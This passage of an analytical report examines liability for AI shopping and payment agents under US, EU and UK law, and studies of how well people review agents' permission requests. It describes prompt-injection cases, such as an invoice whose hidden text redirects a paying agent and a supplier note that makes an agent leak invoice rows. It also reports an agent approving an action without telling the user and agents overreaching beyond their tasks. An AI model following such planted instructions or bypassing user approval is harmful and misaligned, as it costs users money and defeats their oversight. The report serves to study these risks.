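The architecture firm can't use this rule for its forty desk lamps, because the rule covers only individuals. It would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may let a buyer cancel if the seller knew or should have known about the error. An order for forty lamps from a firm with three architects might qualify, but an order for six lamps probably wouldn't.

### How the large banks responded

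Banks began to tighten their terms in October 2026, when customers were already using agents such as Muse. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected personal agents active inside accounts. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by October 22, banks were rewriting their terms to ban the agents.

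Colliander describes the changes at six banks:

| Bank | Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | October 27 | Forbids third parties to log in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI in accepts all risks and losses, including from unintended actions |
| Bank of America | October 27 | Warned customers against giving agents their login details |
| Citi | Week of November 16 | Makes customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login or hackers break into it |
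| PNC | Week of November 16 | Changed its terms |
| Citizens | By November 23 | Emailed customers a message similar to the other banks' |
| Wells Fargo | November 24 | Treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, including when the agent exceeds its mandate |

Colliander relies on a TechCrunch report of November 18 for Citi's clause. Wells Fargo's own *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) confirms the main point about that bank. It tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to restrict or block some of these tools.

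According to Colliander, under the full Wells Fargo agreement the bank has no duty to check an agent's authority and doesn't monitor agents' transactions. The customer must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof of having done so, and show it if the bank asks. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when this happens.

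That is a fair description of the problem, but the clause makes the customer responsible for a lot. In terms of the four roles, Wells Fargo treats the account holder as authoriser, overseer and loss-bearer, and declines to oversee the agent itself. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, observed that consumers approve goals rather than every click. A customer who asked an agent to pay the electricity bill on time may not know which actions they are now responsible for.

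The banks do have security reasons. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may not be able to tell whether the agent, the customer or a thief is logging in. Panelists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their defences for humans, not for software using a customer's credentials. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

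Banks also have a commercial motive. Colliander points out that agents could move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would make deposits more expensive for banks. Several banks are developing their own AI assistants, and Citi's new terms reportedly don't apply to its own agents. A bank can control its own software, so security concerns could still justify treating outside agents differently, but they don't explain why a customer should pay for a theft from someone else's server.

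Changing the terms also doesn't by itself keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of Use* treat entry by AI agents "designed to circumvent any restriction" as unauthorised, but an agent in an ordinary browser can be hard to detect, as Amazon found. Even if the agent's entry breaks the bank's rules, the payment can still be authorised under Regulation E, because authorisation depends on what the customer allowed.

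### What a contract can't take away

The banks' terms can't override Regulation E. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, no agreement may contain "a waiver of any right" that the Act gives a consumer, and the official commentary bars agreements that raise the customer's liability above the regulation's limits. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed almost this situation in published answers to banks' questions. It said a bank could not rely on a clause that removes the protections from customers who share account information with a third party. Courts aren't bound by this guidance, but they must apply the Act.

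JPMorgan's rule about unintended actions may change little, because a customer who gives an agent a password is probably already liable when the agent exceeds its instructions. Citi's reported clause on hacking is much harder to defend. If a thief steals a login from an AI company and empties a personal account, Regulation E makes the bank responsible for most of the loss, and the bank can't contract out of that.

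The regulation supports only part of Wells Fargo's demand for proof. The customer does need to tell the bank that an agent no longer has permission, because until then the exception for shared passwords may apply. But they don't have to prove that they also withdrew the agent's access elsewhere. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told an agent to stop and it carried on regardless. For a personal account, the answer should depend on whether the customer had told the bank. If they had, the later transfers are probably unauthorised, however the agent behaved.

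Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows, according to Colliander. This makes the terms easier to defend in court, but few customers will know what the law allows. Someone who reads that they use an agent at their own risk may never ask for a refund that the bank owes them. The terms could therefore save banks money even where a court would refuse to enforce them. The terms matter more for business accounts, which don't have the same protection.

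Regulators have started to look at banks' policies on AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 7, 2026). A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether six major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. An examination isn't a finding that any bank broke the law. All six banks operate under national charters, so they may argue that federal law limits what California can do about their terms.

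Federal agencies have done less, leaving agentic AI out of their guidance over the year while state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, as Pape reported on September 24 in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Representative Bill Foster worries about whether the law is clear enough on what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong. Without new rules, courts will probably have to clarify it. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

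### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If Maria sues the company behind her agent, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to pay the builder $3,000.

AB 316 applies to users as well as companies. If Maria's agent harmed a shop and the shop sued her, she couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either. The law thus ensures that a person or a company is held responsible, but it doesn't determine which one.

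It also doesn't automatically make anyone liable. Maria would still have to show that the company owed her a duty, failed in that duty, and caused her loss by failing. The company could argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that she shared the blame because her instructions were unclear. It might also rely on a liability limit in its terms of service.

Negligence claims over bad purchases are also difficult because California courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the two sides have a contract. An agent that wastes $3,000 has usually caused only a financial loss. Maria might have to sue for breach of contract or under consumer protection law instead, and AB 316 wouldn't add promises to her contract that the AI company didn't make.

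## Who must approve and who pays under British and European rules?

American law mostly deals with an agent's payment after the money has gone. Under British and European rules, a bank must also normally confirm that its customer is behind an online payment before letting it through. This check works well when an agent stops at the checkout and asks the user to approve, but much less well when the user wants the agent to buy something later at a price nobody knows yet.

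### One amount, one payee

Strong customer authentication comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The payer must pass two of three kinds of check: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The two must be independent, so that a thief who steals the password doesn't also get past the other check.

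These checks show that the right person was there, but not what that person agreed to. For online payments, the rules therefore tie the approval to a particular amount and payee:

1. The payer sees the amount and who will receive it.
2. The payer passes the two checks, which produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.
3. The bank compares the payment with the code. If the amount or the payee has changed, the code no longer works.

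Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a June discussion about an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product it is looking for at £202. If the user had authenticated a £200 payment to that shop, the authentication code would not work for a £202 payment.

An agent that asks the user to approve the payment at checkout can easily meet this rule, whether it uses ChatGPT Wallet or a closed AP2 mandate. A fingerprint on the user's own phone can supply both authentication factors.

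Open mandates are harder to fit to these rules. When Maria approved up to $120 for running shoes from either of two shops, there was no final price or chosen shop to tie a code to. The rules allow some flexibility on the amount. If the final price of a card payment isn't known in advance, as at a hotel, the payer can approve a maximum for the bank to set aside. The rules are much less flexible about the payee, so if Maria were in Europe, she could probably approve up to €120 for one shop but not let the agent choose between two.

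In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury suggests some ways around this. The customer could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, which would then use a token from that check for later payments. Or the customer could add favourite shops to the bank's list of trusted beneficiaries, which lets the bank skip the checks for those shops. The list seems legally safer because it is an explicit exemption. The token is harder to reconcile with the rule on amount and payee, since the customer authenticates before seeing the price of later purchases.

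The EU's technical standards contain other exemptions that agents could use. Banks can skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five such payments or spent €100 since the last check. They can also skip it for payments of up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough and the payment doesn't look risky. An agent might buy three books at €30 each without triggering a check. Banks don't have to use these exemptions, and PSD2 gives them a reason to be careful. If a bank didn't require strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

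### Why an agent's purchase isn't like a subscription

When a gym charges a member every month, the gym starts the payment. The industry calls this a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). The member authenticates when signing up, and later charges need no further check. Agent companies would find it convenient if their agents' purchases counted as merchant-initiated too.

Purchases made by an agent probably don't qualify for the exemption for merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) identifies several problems under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment, so the merchant didn't. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, under an agreement between them, but a customer using an agent gives it to the agent. Finally, the exemption covers only payments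 made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

The point about the mandate seems the strongest. An agent company could contest the other points by arguing that a sleeping customer isn't involved in the payment. It would have more trouble arguing that Maria's agreement with her agent is an agreement with the shop. Marking the payment as merchant-initiated in the card system doesn't help the company because, as Berryman notes, the label only records what the sender calls the payment.

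A standing mandate to the merchant would still qualify. Maria could let a supermarket send coffee whenever she is due to run out and charge her card each time. PSD2 would give her eight weeks to reclaim a payment the merchant initiated if she hadn't agreed an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. But such a mandate works only for a shop she has already chosen, and a shopping agent is useful largely because it can look elsewhere.

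### The new EU regulation

The Payment Services Regulation isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its text on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The rules would start to apply in stages, between 18 and 21 months after official publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the regulation is published in January 2027, that would be between July and October 2028. Until then PSD2 applies, and it doesn't define merchant-initiated transactions.

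The regulation would also require banks to refund, within 15 business days and subject to conditions, customers who were tricked by someone posing as the bank. Banks would also have to compare the payee's name with the account number on every transfer. The refund wouldn't cover someone whose agent paid a fraudster posing as a shop, but the name check might help them if the agent doesn't ignore a mismatch.

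### Refund first, argue later

A European customer's bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. On October 15, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice decided what happens when the bank blames the customer. CJEU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman in Poland who was selling something online when she followed a fraudster's link to a fake copy of her bank's website and entered her login there. The fraudster took about €700, and her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

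The court held that a bank must refund the customer first, even in that situation. The only exception is where the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. After refunding the customer, the bank can try to recover the money, but it has to prove the gross negligence.

A customer whose login leaks from an agent company could rely on this ruling to get the money back quickly. They might have to return it, though, because the bank could argue that giving the login to an agent was itself grossly negligent. American customers are better off here, since carelessness doesn't raise the limit on their liability. The ruling covers only unauthorised payments, so it doesn't settle whether a payment made by the customer's own agent counts as unauthorised.

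### An invoice with hidden instructions

Britain has two routes to a refund for a fraudulent payment:

- **Unauthorised payments.** The Payment Services Regulations 2017, which Britain based on PSD2, require a prompt refund if the payer didn't consent. The payer's share of the loss is at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.
- **Authorised push payment fraud.** This is the term for a scam in which the victim makes the transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover), up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100. The rule covers bank transfers within the UK, not card payments.

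*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on December 2 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical case that may fall between the two. A microbusiness uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner never clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

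If the invoice was for £950, the owner would probably try the first route and say that they never consented to pay a stranger. But a payer can consent in advance and to a series of payments. The bank can reply that the owner agreed to let the agent pay invoices below £1,000, including this one.

A lot depends on how the owner set up the agent. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from discretion to choose who gets paid. An owner who gave only the narrower authority has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. But the limits may be recorded only by the agent company, while the bank received the instruction in the usual way. The 2017 regulations help the owner a little, because a record that somebody used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank could still allege gross negligence and try to make the firm bear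 the whole £950.

On the second route, the firm is small enough to qualify and could recover at least £850. But the rules define the scam as one in which a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying. Here the fraudster misled an AI agent, and the rules don't specify whether that counts. The claim would be fairly simple if the firm's bookkeeper had read the invoice and paid it, because a person acting for the firm would have believed a lie.

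| Who paid the fake invoice | Refund as an unauthorised payment? | Refund as authorised push payment fraud? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner, who believed it | No | Probably |
| A bookkeeper, who believed it | Probably not | Probably |
| An agent, which followed hidden text | Disputed | Disputed |
| A thief with the firm's login | Yes, unless the firm was grossly negligent | No |

A bank can, without contradicting itself, treat the payment as the owner's on the first route and the deception as the software's on the second. It can say that the owner agreed in advance to payments of this kind and that nobody lied to the owner. Extending the definition of the scam to cover software that pays on a customer's behalf would close this gap, and would be a smaller change than redefining consent.

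Strong authentication might have prevented the loss. The fraudster's account was new, so it wouldn't have been on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank would normally have asked the owner to approve the transfer. The fraud could therefore succeed only if the agent could pass that check itself or the bank used another exemption.

The owner could also sue the bank, but the UK Supreme Court made this harder in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). It held that a bank has no general duty to question a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster deceived the customer into giving it. A bank must make enquiries, however, if someone acting for the customer gives the instruction and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that this person is defrauding the customer. The court had human agents in mind, such as a dishonest company director, and it is unclear whether hijacked software would count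 as an agent.

### What British regulators expect of firms

The four British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of October 30, describes their work on personal AI agents and how existing law applies to these agents. On November 16, DRCF (2026) followed with a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of firms bringing such agents to market.

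The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

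*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and to be able to control the risks in real time. Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) adds that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice.

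In RUSI's microbusiness example, a bank that had asked these questions might have learned that the agent was allowed to pay only existing suppliers, and could then have refused the transfer. But the guidance doesn't specify who bears the loss if the bank never asked. It tells firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. A cautious bank could reasonably respond by blocking agents.

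The FCA also warned companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them from needing its authorisation. A company that starts payments from people's bank accounts generally needs this authorisation, and the 2017 regulations require companies that have it to compensate the bank for unauthorised payments they are responsible for. Without the authorisation requirement, banks would bear most of the burden. A participant at the roundtable Clifford Chance describes raised this concern, saying that regulators may be able to reach only financial institutions while technology companies remain unregulated.

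### Naming a manager instead of a customer

The FCA's guidance leaves responsibility for compliance with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve each senior manager individually, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

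Regulators have used these powers after a technology failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier involved. If a bank relied on another company's AI agent without checking it properly, one of its managers could face a similar penalty.

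The manager's name shows who was supposed to make sure the firm's systems worked, not whose money the agent spent. The manager doesn't approve individual purchases or owe the customer a refund. Of the four roles, the manager's is closest to the overseer's, but it covers the whole service, not one agent's orders. A manager also has powers that a customer lacks, such as hiring more staff, changing everyone's spending limits, or switching the service off.

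Under the regime, if Maria brings her own agent to a British bank, the bank's managers are responsible for how the bank deals with it, but not for how it was built. The regime also hasn't generally covered companies that hold only a payment or electronic money licence, the kind an agent company might apply for. The EU has no equivalent for the whole bloc, but its Digital Operational Resilience Act makes a financial firm's management body responsible as a group for technology risk, and it covers payment companies.

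### When the agent's maker could be liable

Someone who can't recover money from a bank may want to claim against the company that made the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

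The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and data loss. Suppose Maria, in Madrid, asks her agent for a new e-bike battery. The agent orders one that doesn't fit her charger, and the battery catches fire, burning her hand and her sofa. If a court found the agent defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, its maker could have to compensate her for both. The court could order the company to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect if the technology made one too difficult to prove and Maria showed that one was likely. The company couldn't avoid any of this through its terms of service.

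However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when an agent pays a builder €3,000 instead of €300 or books flights for the wrong weekend. It also allows claims only for harm to individuals, and it excludes property that they use exclusively for work. RUSI's microbusiness couldn't use it to recover its £950, because the claimant is a business and the loss is only money. The directive doesn't bind Britain, whose own product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software.

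Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for the developers of AI models. The gap is probably smaller than Rossini suggests for injuries in the EU, because the directive also covers the makers of defective components, and a language model inside an agent could count as a component. But there is a gap for purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. A European who loses only money to an agent's mistake therefore has to rely on the contract with the company or on national law, much as Maria would in California.

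## Do people who approve an agent's actions check them?

Strong customer authentication, AP2's mandates and ChatGPT Wallet's confirmation step all work better if people read what they are approving. In recent experiments, however, people often approved harmful requests from agents, sometimes with evidence of the harm in front of them. Much of this approval was probably nominal, meaning that people lacked the information, time or power to refuse.

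In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues recount in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Those earlier researchers also described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence. Much of this work concerned equipment such as autopilots, so it is more useful as history than as evidence about shopping agents.

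There are at least three reasons why someone might approve a request without really checking it:

- They get too many requests to read.
- The request hides its consequences.
- They are under pressure to finish.

Approvers who have stopped reading requests need a different remedy from those who can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A clearer screen doesn't help people who don't read it, and people who can't recognize a harmful request still won't be able to if they get fewer requests.

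Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four approval screens. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, examined whether people do better by writing rules in advance. For evidence from ordinary use, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests.

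| | Too many requests | Hidden consequences | Pressure to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues | Not tested | Good support | Not tested |
| Yan | Doesn't fit well | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues | Support | Support | Not tested |
| Salerno and colleagues | Support, self-reported | Weak support | Support, self-reported |

### Requests that hide their consequences

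Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

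Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers on requests like this one, along with simpler violations and legitimate requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in total. The screens gave progressively more help:

1. The **short prompt** briefly described the action.
2. The **detailed prompt** added specifics, such as the exact file and recipient.
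3. The **log** added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order.
4. The **ledger** contained the same facts as the log, but it put the user's instructions first and stated the consequence in a sentence or two. In the invoice example, it said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
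| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The ledger may therefore not have reduced unsafe approvals, although people decided faster with it.

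The ledger was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A single statement may be too short to explain a file that the agent assembled from several others. People using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 requests in which the violation was visible in the request itself, so hidden consequences can't fully explain why people approved violations.

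The experiment was small, with 20 people per screen, and Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers more reason to be suspicious than a real user would have. The ledger's statements were always correct in the experiment, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them flagged 107 of 120 violations.

People can also miss what a command does when its name is familiar. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players approved only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command runs whichever script the project has named "analyze". The log just above the prompt showed that this script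 would send data to an outside server, so most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand it. The game was informal, and about a third of its commands were threats.

Zhong and colleagues found similar cases in ordinary use. Of their 290 reports, 105 involved user review, and in 31 of these the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run any code in that file, even though the request looks routine.

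### Too many requests

In 80 of the 105 reports, a group that overlaps with those 31, the user had approved everything in advance by letting the agent act without asking, so they did not even nominally approve individual actions. Some coding agents can generate hundreds of approval prompts in a session, and people who get tired of answering them can turn them off by switching to what programmers call "YOLO mode".

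These counts can't measure how often review fails. Zhong and colleagues collected reports from GitHub, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database, and people rarely post about a session in which nothing went wrong. An AI agent initially labelled most of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels.

People who leave the prompts on can develop approval fatigue, meaning they check requests less carefully as they answer more of them. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

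The best direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

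That drop looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, or cared less because the test environment contained nothing of theirs. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

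Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, so this difference fits the first two causes.

AI companies have responded to approval fatigue in ways that can make it harder to tell who approved what. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents tend either to ask about everything or to let a language model decide. Claude's chatbot has a "Needs approval" setting, but even with it on, the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one test, it created an email draft this way. An investigator who looked only at the settings might conclude that the user had approved an action the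 user never saw.

### Pressure to finish

A deadline can make someone careless even about a single request. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. One described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. In 12 separate interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said much the same about working in a hurry.

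In the survey, respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

- 47.7% said they read them carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve them by default.

The first figure is probably too high. People tend to overstate how carefully they check things, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although they were different people in a different setting. Salerno and colleagues also recruited partly through their contacts and social media, so their respondents may not be typical.

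Of the three causes, time pressure has the weakest evidence, because none of the four studies compared people who had a deadline with people who didn't. In one survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip an agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but that answer doesn't separate time pressure from the amount of information. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested whether 303 people would notice an agent deceiving them, offers some indirect support. It lists "task-focused tunneling", in which people concentrate on the job and overlook the danger, as one of six ways people failed.

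Practitioners seem to check risky actions more carefully. Three quarters said they do so when an action would write or delete something or give the agent higher privileges. A person who skims most requests might still read one to spend money.

### Rules written in advance

Someone who writes rules before the agent starts can avoid both the stream of requests and the rush. Yan tested this with people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's task and 7 went beyond it, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. After exclusions set out in the preregistration, 113 of 121 participants remained, in three groups:

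- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on actions that an AI model hadn't already allowed.
- 35 people wrote their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for those who decided on every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The rule writers also blocked a smaller share than the group with the AI model, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, including 94% in the group that decided on every action.

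The rules did little because they rarely determined whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most overreaching actions came back to them as requests. They approved 133 of the 199 requests, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

None of the three causes explains this well. People who wrote rules approved a larger share of the overreaching requests than people who decided on everything, even though they saw fewer requests overall (about 11 on average, compared with 18). The requests also stated the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan's data can't test this explanation, because people who wrote rules saw only the kinds of request they had asked to see.

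Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant liked the idea. All 31 rule-writers who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many real travellers would welcome that call. Someone who gives such an approval may have changed their mind about what the agent could do, rather than failed to read the request. In that case, the human of record would be answerable for something they did authorise.

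The later recruits all went into the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was similar (25 points) among participants who joined earlier. A bigger limitation is that nobody's money or data was at stake.

Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, even though one group blocked much less. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but they missed faults that didn't, often while feeling highly confident. A human of record could therefore sincerely say they had checked a purchase and still have missed what was wrong with it.

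### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take *N* actions a day, a share *p* of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that get through is

*N × p × (1 − c)*.

If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 1 in 200 is wrong, two are wrong each day. Reviewing all 400 at 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes.

| | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
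| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong actions caught per day | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong actions let through per day | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Review time per wrong action caught | 83 minutes | 250 minutes |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has established a typical workload or error rate for agents that make payments, and both will vary a lot between companies. But the numbers show how few mistakes a reviewer can catch for the time spent. The second reviewer works for over four hours for each mistake caught, and sees about 1,000 correct actions in that time.

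If each wrong action cost the company $200, which is close to the average agent order in late 2026, the first reviewer would save $240 a day and the second $80. At 100 minutes of review a day, that is $144 and $48 an hour. Review could be worth paying for in the first case but barely in the second, especially since the company could recover some of the money by returning goods.

At the rates found in the ledger results, a reviewer would let through only about 0.5 wrong actions a day, but would need about 3 hours and 40 minutes and would refuse 57 of the 398 correct actions. Someone would then have to deal with those refusals, and might well tell the reviewer to be less strict.

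A reviewer who saw two wrong actions in 400 would probably refuse fewer correct actions than the volunteers did, but miss more wrong ones. People doing visual searches and similar tasks miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Two wrong actions in 400 is a rate of 0.5%, one-twentieth of the rate in that experiment.

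Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three people each catch 20% of wrong actions independently and the majority decides, they catch only about 10%. If any one of them can block an action, they catch about 49%, but they spend three times as much time in total as one reviewer and refuse more correct actions. In practice they would probably catch fewer wrong actions, because a misleading request tends to fool all of them. Reviewing fewer actions may be a better use of the same time, provided the agent asks about the right ones.

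### Approvals of real payments

No published study seems to have examined whether people catch an agent's mistakes when approving real payments. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) had agents spend real stablecoins on 80 payment tasks, but it graded the agents, not human approvers. All 12 agent configurations passed one task by buying the same four pieces of company data for three cents, but this does not show whether a person would have noticed a bad purchase.

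Yan's simulated day included two purchases that nobody had asked for. Among people who decided on every action, 12 of 34 approved $12 of travel insurance and 11 of 34 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Among people who had chosen "ask" for spending, 19 of 31 approved each purchase. These results come closest to testing payment approvals, but the money was imaginary and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

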